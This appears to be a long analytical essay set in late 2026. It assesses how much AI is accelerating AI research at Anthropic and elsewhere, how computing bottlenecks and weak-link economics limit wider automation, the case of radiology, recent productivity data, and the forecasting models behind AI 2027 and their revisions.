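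Anthropic's policy sets a threshold of progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic put the speedup below two in its public risk report. Brinsa says METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's comparison with the best earlier rate is stricter than METR's comparison with March 2024 to October 2025, so a figure of 1.9 on METR's measure doesn't show whether the threshold was crossed.

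None of this amounts to automated research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". AI may have done even less at Google, where the safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end speedup.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

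If AI is taking over the coding, how far it can automate AI research depends a lot on how well it chooses directions and interprets results. METR (2026) has begun to test these skills. In September 2026, before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, it tried the model on five tasks relevant to AI R&D. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and a computer can score the result. Another used a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated, a task where no program can determine the right answer.

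METR's update of 20 November, whose title describes abilities relevant to AI R&D as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure", includes the two judgement tasks on which models did badly. These were designing AI evaluations, where none of the results was useful, and scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation takes judgement because the designer has to choose an ability worth measuring, find tasks that reveal it and foresee how a model could score well without it. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by weak results on open-ended tasks and said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

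These results fit a remark Kwa quotes from Anthropic's April system card for Mythos Preview, that the acceleration is "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". But on Anthropic's least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. So AI is improving quickly at some vaguely specified tasks, at least when the result is code.

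Weak judgement may also matter less if experiments are cheap. If one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in 20 of an AI's, the AI can find as many good ideas by running four times as many experiments. A company can easily afford this when each experiment takes an hour on one chip. It can't if each takes a month on thousands of chips, so it will still want the researcher. Because good judgement saves computing power, a shortage of either makes the other more valuable.

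### Will computing power hold research back?

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation divides progress into two sources, more training compute and better algorithms that get more out of it. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. They have to improve three times as fast if they had provided half the earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they had provided two thirds.

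Researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms. If labour and computing power are equally important and computing power stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup in algorithms. Cotra uses a speedup of two to three times, so labour has to rise four- to ninefold. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that labour is now about ten times as productive. She notes that this is close to the 12-fold figure in Anthropic's polls.

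Cotra's estimate of ten is far above Kwa's 2.5, but the two measure different things. Kwa used the code merged in the second quarter and ignored help with other work, while Cotra worked backwards from benchmark progress up to October. If the true acceleration was 1.4, or AI caused less of it than METR thinks, her estimate would be much lower. The agreement with the polls is not strong support, because people estimate their own uplift badly.

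Her method also assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing computing power, though at a falling rate. Those who expect a computing bottleneck doubt this. They think experiments and researchers are closer to left and right shoes, so that an extra million researchers would be little use without more chips. The elasticity of substitution can express either view. If labour *L* and computing power *C* both start at 1 and have equal weight, total research effort is:

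effort = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 this becomes √*L* × √*C*, as in Cotra's calculation. The table shows what happens when AI multiplies labour but computing power stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
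| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |

If AI's help with research has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace, the top row is wrong. The second row is doubtful too if Cotra is right that algorithms had to improve at least 2.5 times as fast. But the last two rows are almost the same at ten times the labour and differ clearly only much later, so today's speedup can't show whether computing power will become a serious limit when AI does nearly all the work.

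Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, reaches a similar conclusion in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in models led to a large increase in labour. On the second stage, he thinks METR's result rules out the strongest bottleneck views but not a later bottleneck. He thinks the third is slightly stronger than he had believed, because some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, came from progress being easier.

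The stages constrain one another, because someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration still has to explain why progress became faster, and may have to conclude that ordinary research effort pays off better than expected. METR's findings make Davidson expect AI to automate AI R&D sooner, but they only moderately raise his estimate of the chance that progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power. Even if it did not keep accelerating, he would expect full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

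Mowshowitz is less cautious. He stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, and he thinks AI may soon improve itself with little human help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says that METR's statement about obvious bottlenecks applies to the next year. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the statement, so outsiders can't check which bottlenecks METR considered or how close they were. The statement is fair evidence against a sudden stop in 2027 but weak evidence about what happens after researchers' labour has grown a hundredfold.

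Forethought, a research organisation, has examined two limits that would remain even if AI did all the research. A fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models may take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress but sees ways around them, because better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. It is uncertain whether such savings will come quickly enough. Davidson adds that some algorithms may show their value only in very large models, so small experiments couldn't replace large ones for testing them.

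In practice the supply of computing power is growing, and Kwa says it is tripling every year. With Greenblatt's exponents, that growth alone raises research effort about 1.6-fold annually. If computing power were the bottleneck, the pace of research would depend on the supply of chips, so progress could stay fast without accelerating much further.

### Does faster AI research help every field?

METR's estimate covers tasks that someone can specify clearly and grade, and METR considers the link to wider abilities uncertain. Some evidence suggests that the acceleration extends beyond such tasks. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and AI has improved rapidly at freelance projects that people have to judge. However, Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and developers can most easily train models on the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks. Nobody has a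 trend for judgement tasks, so AI may be improving twice as fast as before at programming but no faster at choosing what to program. METR could test this by giving the same evaluation-design task to several generations of models and asking its staff to grade the results on a scale.

Faster AI research should most benefit fields that already follow coding with a delay. METR's 50-fold gap between time horizons in computer use and software amounts to a delay of about 23 months if horizons double every four months. If AI research became twice as productive and horizons in both fields doubled every two months, the delay would shrink to about 11 months, with the gap still 50-fold.

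Faster AI research does less for a field whose progress also depends on something slow, so Amdahl's law applies outside the laboratory too. Tesla's driving software has doubled its time horizon about every 20 months. Suppose, for illustration, that half of that progress came from better models and half from road data that arrived at a constant pace. Doubling the speed of the first half would speed up overall progress by only 50%. The doubling time would fall to about 13 months, which is still far longer than coding's.

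How far AI R&D can remove these limits depends on what it discovers. Better coding environments would do little for medicine, but a method that let models learn from far fewer examples could help a great deal, because doctors become competent after seeing thousands of patients, not billions. Doctors and managers also improve with little feedback, even though doctors often never learn how a patient fared and managers may wait years to see whether a strategy worked. So if researchers find a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, which Erdil considers the main missing ingredient, AI could match people in these fields despite the present shortage of data and feedback.

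AI would probably need new evidence to get much further than people have. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, however quickly an AI designs it. Simulations could replace some trials, but researchers would first have to check them against real patients.

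## What does uneven progress mean for the automation of the whole economy?

Steps that AI can't speed up limit other work as well as medical research, where trials can involve a five-year wait for survival data. Hospitals, law firms and factories all combine tasks that AI does well with tasks it does badly. A forecaster who knew exactly how good AI would be at each task in 2030 would still have to work out how much more these organisations would produce and how many people they would employ.

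### From tasks to jobs

Economists usually start from the task-based view of work, in which a job is a bundle of tasks and a firm chooses between a person and a machine for each task by comparing their costs. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and writes ten letters an hour, while a machine costs $10 an hour and writes four. Each letter costs $3 if the clerk writes it and $2.50 if the machine does, so the firm uses the machine even though it is slower. A machine that outperforms everyone may also go unused because it is too expensive.

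Being able to do each of a job's tasks separately is not enough to do the job. Ho argues that even though any job can be split into one-second tasks, it does not follow that an AI able to do every one-second task could run the economy. Each task depends on what came before, and when the result is bad, it is hard to tell which task was at fault. He gives the example of email. Models write good emails in seconds, but a follow-up reply depends on the earlier conversation and on what the sender wants, and the model usually knows neither.

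### Complements and substitutes

Suppose an insurer's staff inspect damaged houses and write reports on them. The two tasks are complements, because a report is of little use if nobody has inspected the house. If the insurer could settle some claims from paperwork alone, the tasks would be partly substitutes.

Economists often describe such cases with a constant-elasticity production function, the formula used above to combine research labour and computing power. Here it combines reports and inspections, which both start at 1 and have equal weight. The elasticity σ is low for complements and high for substitutes. The table shows what happens when AI multiplies the reports while the same people keep doing the inspections.

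| Elasticity σ | 10 times the reports | 100 times the reports | 100 times the reports, twice the inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 times the output | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 3.9 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 14 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | 33 times |

In the top row, going from 10 to 100 times as many reports adds almost nothing to output, while doubling the inspections doubles it. In the bottom row, nearly all of the gain comes from the extra reports.

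The insurer could also send its report writers out to inspect houses. If the two tasks were perfect complements and everyone could do both, output would nearly double, as Amdahl's law predicts. How much a firm gains from AI therefore depends partly on whether the workers freed by AI can do the remaining work.

### Weak links

The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 O-ring theory of production after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break up in 1986. In his model, a product's value depends on the quality of the work on each task, with those qualities multiplied together. If ten tasks each go 99% right, the product keeps 90% of its value. If one of them goes only 50% right, the product keeps 46%, and perfecting the other nine would raise that only to 50%.

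Stanford economist Charles Jones says that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what would happen if AI did some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of GDP, then GDP is multiplied by:

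(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks automated | Share of GDP | Gain at σ = 0.25 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 14% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited software would add less than 1% to GDP and unlimited cognitive work would add a little under 20%. Their 2% figure is based on the publishing industry, which includes software companies. Many programmers work for banks, shops and governments instead, so including their work would give a larger gain.

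Part of the case for the low σ comes from the history of computers. Since 2000 computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%, as one would expect if firms need other things to go with their computing. But the gain from cognitive work ranges from 14% to 238% depending on σ, and nobody has measured σ for machines that can read, plan and hold a conversation.

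The calculation also assumes that displaced office workers stay idle. If they instead raised the output of all other tasks by 20%, the gain from automating cognitive work would be about 43% at σ = 0.3.

Because weak links limit output, most of the gain from automation comes late, when few tasks are left to automate. With the same σ, infinite productivity at 95% of tasks would make output only about 3.6 times as large. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5% of tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia or rewiring an old building.

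In the past, too, growth seems to have depended on how many tasks machines could do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American firms would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and machines don't explain, if they had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never automated another task. The figure is shaky, because the researchers asked ChatGPT how many tasks firms had automated in each period. If the true rate of automation was half as high, most of the economy-wide evidence that machines improve faster than people disappears. But if the estimate is roughly right, a forecaster of economic growth should pay more attention to how many kinds of work AI can take over than to how far ahead it gets in coding.

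Jones and Tonetti also simulate two futures. In one, machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The scenarios differ mainly in whether the reference class is the whole economy or its fastest-improving industry.

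Some people expect much faster growth than in either scenario. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30% a year by 2040, because Bayesian Investor thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Both sides can accept the same formula and still disagree about how soon AI will be able to do the last few tasks, and the coding trend can't settle that question.

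Weak links limit the harm AI can do less than they limit its contribution to growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that damaging one link can be enough to break a chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software could therefore do little for growth and still help someone attack the financial system.

### Reorganising work around AI

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms can find new ways to do a task but can't drop it. Real firms can sometimes drop tasks. When hospitals replaced X-ray film with digital images in the early 2000s, nobody had to develop or carry films any more. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital rose 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year.

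A firm can also narrow a task until AI can do all of it. IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage caused by diabetes, is one of the few programs allowed to work without a doctor reading the image. It accepts only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with such damage, and it needs two sharp photographs of a set kind. If the photographs are poor, it refers the patient to a specialist, so it never has to match an eye doctor on difficult cases.

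Changes like these let firms get more out of AI than a fixed list of tasks would suggest, but they take time and can raise problems that a better model would not remove. For example, Ho writes that fully automating email might require people to record their conversations routinely, which would raise privacy and security problems and require new social norms.

### Radiology since 2016

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that "It might be ten years", as Inside Story quotes him. Radiology looked easy to automate because the images are digital, hospitals have large archives of them, and researchers can score a model against expert diagnoses.

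Hinton was partly right about image reading. In 2017 a model called CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, roughly three quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. Some of these devices read certain images at least as well as trained radiologists.

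The number of active radiologists in the United States has nonetheless risen by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology employment will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

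Hinton's advice about the profession was an aggregation error. He later said that he had been talking only about image analysis. Gans, an economist who heard the original remark, also separates Hinton's prediction about a task, which was within his expertise, from his advice about a profession, which depended on much that was outside it.

One common explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists there spent only 36% of their time reading scans. They also supervised examinations, advised other doctors and taught. Another explanation is that demand rose. Caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made imaging faster and cheaper.

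These two explanations are not enough. If AI had taken over all the reading, 64% of the work on each case would remain. With 25% more cases, hospitals would need a fifth fewer radiologists (1.25 × 0.64 = 0.8). Caseloads would have to grow by 56% to keep everyone employed. That is possible, since Americans' use of imaging grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008, but it had not happened by 2025. Reading may also now take up more than 36% of the work, as one reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists work from home and do almost nothing but read images. The main reason radiologists kept their jobs must be that AI has not taken over most of the reading.

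### Ability, law, liability and cost

Part of the reason is that the tools are less capable than their benchmark scores suggest. Most models detect one condition in one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. A model's accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital it wasn't trained on. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

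Pairing a human with software doesn't always help. An early kind of software for reading mammograms did well in trials, but in ordinary clinics it led to 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who used such software spotted barely half of the cancers, while those without it spotted 68%. Many seemed to assume that an image was clear if the software had marked nothing. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that today's detection software can also slow radiologists down, because they have to check every finding.

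Other obstacles would remain even if the models were perfect. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. The FDA requires much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, and developers who retrain an approved model need approval again. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of US malpractice payouts, and some insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. The maker of IDx-DR dealt with this by promising to pay for the program's mistakes itself.

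Hospitals also have to decide whether the savings justify the work of adopting AI. They need to test each tool on their own scans, and they would have to seek exceptions to the billing rules if the readings were fully automatic. A 2024 investigation estimated that only 48% of radiologists used AI.

The forum post *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that law and insurance matter more than Mousa allows, so radiology is a poor guide to jobs without such barriers. Programming is one of those jobs, since programmers need no licence and a company can let AI write code without asking a regulator. If the post is right, AI could replace programmers sooner than radiologists even if it were equally good at both jobs. It is hard to estimate from American data alone how much law has slowed automation in radiology, because nearly every US hospital faces the same rules. Comparing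 hospitals in countries with different rules about who must sign a radiology report would help.

People who cite radiology to reassure other workers can also choose the wrong reference class. Christoph Herpfer, an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, concludes from radiology that most jobs are probably fairly safe in the medium run, unless AI makes a great leap in generality. But most radiology tools of the past decade were narrow detectors, while the models that now write software are general. In content moderation, where no law requires a professional's signature, Facebook already automates 94% of decisions and Instagram 98%.

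AI can also speed up one step of a process while leaving shortages at others. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) puts the San Francisco Bay Area's shortage of imaging technicians, who take the scans, at 600. Even software that reads scans instantly can't make up for scans that weren't taken because there were too few technicians.

### Productivity in late 2026

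If AI were already automating a large part of the economy, output per hour should be growing unusually fast, and in the United States it may be. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the first official estimate of that growth, an annual rate of 3.6%. The government raised the estimate to 4.9% in December, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). Employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, although the economy was growing strongly.

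Quarterly figures jump around, so growth over a full year is a better guide. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that US productivity grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter. The December revision would raise that to about 2.4% if earlier quarters stayed the same. British output per hour grew 2.5% over the same year, compared with 4.1% the year before, according to McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles in *Q3 2026*. British productivity growth therefore slowed while AI models were improving quickly, though the British figures come from a new method of counting hours.

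A real rise in productivity may not come from AI. When demand picks up, firms often work their existing staff and machines harder, which raises output per hour without any new technology. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the American boom disappears when the figures are adjusted for either this effect or working hours. The statistics can also miss real gains. RAND, a research organisation, notes that GDP largely leaves out the value of free services such as chatbots and often understates improvements in quality.

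We could hardly tell from these national productivity figures whether AI had automated software, let alone whether coding was a good guide to other fields. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, with σ at 0.3, unlimited software would add less than 1% to GDP. Spread over five years, that is under 0.2 percentage points a year, less than the December revision added to annual growth. A large and lasting rise in productivity would be more informative, because it would probably mean AI was helping with many other tasks too.

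### Jobs exposed to AI

Programmers, customer-service agents, marketers and designers work mostly at computers and need no licence, so AI could affect their jobs sooner than those of doctors. Some technology companies, including Snap and Block, have cited AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people. This is weak evidence of automation, since a company may rather talk about AI than about disappointing sales. Layoff announcements also leave out firms that hire more people because AI has made their products cheaper.

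Even reliable job counts would be a poor measure of what AI can do, because employment also depends on demand. Suppose AI halves the cost of both software and customer support by letting each worker do twice as much. If a 1% fall in the price of software raises demand by about 1.5%, customers will buy 2.8 times as much, and employers will need 41% more programmers. If the same fall in the price of support raises demand by only 0.3%, demand will grow by 23% and employers will need 38% fewer agents. The difference in demand is plausible, since companies can find new uses for cheap software, but getting faster answers doesn't lead customers to have more complaints.

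In this example AI improved equally at both jobs, yet a forecaster who looked only at employment would conclude that it was good at customer support and useless at programming. She would learn more by tracking over several years the share of support requests that AI resolves without help and the share of its code changes that companies accept. She could then use job counts to check her assumptions about demand.

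## How do forecasters deal with differences between fields?

No widely read forecast of AI tracks occupations one by one. Most start from data on coding, or on the computing power that AI developers use, and then adjust for the difference between what the data measure and what they are trying to predict. Some predict when AI will be able to write any program and others when it will be able to do any job, so two forecasters can give very different dates even if they agree on how fast AI is improving.

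### AI 2027 and the superhuman coder

The dates in *AI 2027* came from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which presents two models built with FutureSearch, a group of professional forecasters. Both models predict when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and runs efficiently enough for the company to have 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. The definition includes implementing experiments but not deciding which ones to run. Both models therefore use performance on coding tasks to predict coding ability, so they only have to correct for differences between benchmark tasks and a company's real ones.

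The time-horizon-extension model extends METR's chart from the 15-minute horizon that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had at 80% success in March 2025. It assumes a doubling time of 4.5 months, between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work. For METR's tasks, he raised this to ten years because the tasks are tidier and the human workers slower than in real work. This 20-fold increase adds about 19 months to the forecast if the doubling time stays constant. Nikola Jurkovic thought a horizon of six weeks would be enough.

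They also disagreed slightly about how likely growth was to speed up. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, and a 10% chance that each doubling would take 10% longer. The table shows when the horizon reaches each forecaster's requirement in these three cases, before adjusting for cost, unreleased models or AI's help with research.

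| Growth of the horizon | Ten years needed (Lifland) | Six weeks needed (Jurkovic) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% faster | April 2028 | August 2027 |
| Constant doubling time | April 2031 | December 2028 |
| Each doubling 10% slower | March 2039 | February 2031 |

A detailed critique of the models, published online in 2025, objected mainly to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 whatever its starting value. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, Lifland's date would move by less than four months on the accelerating curve, but by more than two years if the doubling time were constant. The measurements therefore give little support to the accelerating forecast, because it barely depends on what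 AI can do today.

Lifland and Jurkovic argued that for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one day to two, because one long project mostly needs the same skills as another. Cotra later expanded this argument. Several workers can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but teams routinely split a year-long project into pieces that take a few weeks. If AI can do the pieces and manage the division, it could keep making progress on projects of any size. She doubts this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. The argument is a good reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it doesn't support 10% in particular or show that acceleration had begun at 15 minutes.

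The horizon has so far grown about as fast as the model predicted. For November 2026, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours if the doubling time stays constant and 12 hours if growth accelerates. METR's usual curve puts GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon at about 8 hours, though such estimates are rough. The uncertain part of the forecast is how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs, which can't be determined by measuring models' horizons.

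### Adding up the gaps

The benchmarks-and-gaps model tries to deal with that problem directly. It uses RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, such as writing scripts to train a model. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores and expected AI to match the best human experts in 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still be unable to do in a real company, and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to close each gap.

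| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 months | 16 months | 12.7 months |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
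| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters nearly agree about month-long tasks, where they can extrapolate METR's trend. They disagree mostly about gaps for which there is little data. For vague goals, Lifland and Jurkovic looked at how much RE-Bench scores fall when a model can't make several attempts and keep the best one. This is a clever use of the available data, but losing the chance to pick the best of several scored attempts is only a small part of working without feedback.

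Adding the medians also makes the total look too short. Lifland's median for vague goals is 6 months, but his 80% range runs from 0.8 to 45 months, and the average of such a lopsided distribution is about 21 months. If several gaps each have a small chance of taking years, there is a considerable chance that at least one will. The model's simulations allow for this, but a reader who repeatedly imagines the most likely next step will arrive at too early a date. *AI 2027* is open to this criticism because its writers built the scenario roughly that way. They said the scenario was faster than their median forecasts but close to what most of them considered the single most likely year.

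Critics also argued that such forecasts have a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI has closed the ones on the list. Many people once assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play excellent chess. A defender replied that most earlier benchmarks were obviously far from real programming, which is less true of RE-Bench, but accepted that this record should worry forecasters.

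A more basic objection is that METR's tasks, unlike AI R&D, are clearly specified and come with tests. In an online debate, one critic said that other tasks, such as graphic design or forecasting, would give a completely different curve, so the date when AI can do a year-long programming project is a poor stand-in for the date when it automates research. A defender replied that METR's trend is about average among the benchmarks people have compared, and that it would be strange for AI to beat people on a wide range of long tasks without automating research. But the defender conceded that nearly all of those benchmarks are also well specified, and that forecasters need data from real research tasks.

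Lifland and Jurkovic say they relied heavily on intuition because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. In December 2025 they reported an error in how their code estimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. With a 1.1-fold speedup today and an 8.5-fold speedup when the superhuman coder arrives, the halfway figure should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The error made the benchmarks-and-gaps median about nine months too early. Feedback had already led Lifland to revise both models in May 2025, which moved their medians from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. His overall forecast, which allowed for mistakes in the models, had been 2030 from the beginning.

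### From coding to every kind of expert work

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced both models at the end of 2025. Its new model predicts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

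By August 2026 the group had accepted much of the criticism of time horizons. It agreed that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough, and that small disagreements about acceleration lead to very different dates. It therefore added data on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI helps their programmers.

The uplift method assumes that the extra speed from AI (the uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold uplift. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast, the date would be a year later. Uplift describes speed on real work, so this method needs no separate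 correction for tidy benchmark tasks. However, the evidence included a survey in which Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speedup, and people judge their own uplift poorly.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* after METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They concluded that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would then rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028.

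Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. To update the model, they kept only the simulated histories that contained such a speedup, and these gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. This is reasonable if the model is broadly right, but the few simulations that remain have unusual settings, and a surprise that large may mean the model left something out. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

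The figure of 1.7 also depends on METR's main estimate of the acceleration, 1.9. If the acceleration were 1.4, METR's lower estimate, and AI's share were still 80%, AI's contribution would be about 1.3.

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think that people were updating on them too quickly. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that the acceleration at Anthropic is evidence about automating AI research, but not about how quickly the resulting AI would master other fields. The AI Futures Project treats mastering other fields as one more milestone of AI research. People who expect slower progress usually think it depends on outside limits, such as how fast anyone can collect data on work unlike research. If they are right, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 and still take years to match the best lawyers and managers.

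The project has partly conceded this. Lifland noted in August that the model assumes progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen the forecast. In a quarter of his simulations, Brendan Halstead set a six-month minimum for the step from automated coder to AI that surpasses all experts, to allow for delays that the model might leave out. These adjustments treat other fields as a group, and the model has no separate estimates for law, medicine or management.

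The other side's best argument is that a superhuman researcher could find ways around a shortage of data. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives this as the reason to expect AI that can do all digital work soon after AI takes over research. But Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher at somewhat under 50% for 2027, and warns that people mix up the date when an AI has an ability, the date when it affects the physical world, and the date when people can no longer change the outcome.

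Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause but did not rule out the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if this experimental computing power grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any further help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more chips.

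Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. He calculates an uplift of only about 1.3 from OpenAI's survey, in which the median researcher would give up 40% of the team or 30% of its computing power to keep the newest models. But OpenAI asked researchers to compare the newest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the figure leaves out whatever uplift GPT-5.2 already provided.

### Gaps between coding and research in other forecasts

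Ryan Greenblatt made his correction for AI research in stages. In August 2025, he expected the time horizon to double every 170 days, which would let AI do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. He then allowed roughly two more years to fully automate research engineering, and another three to 18 months to automate the rest of AI R&D. The two years are close to Lifland's total of 24.5 months for all his gaps except the one for month-long tasks. Greenblatt lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% at the beginning of 2025 to 15%, because the year had brought no very large jumps.

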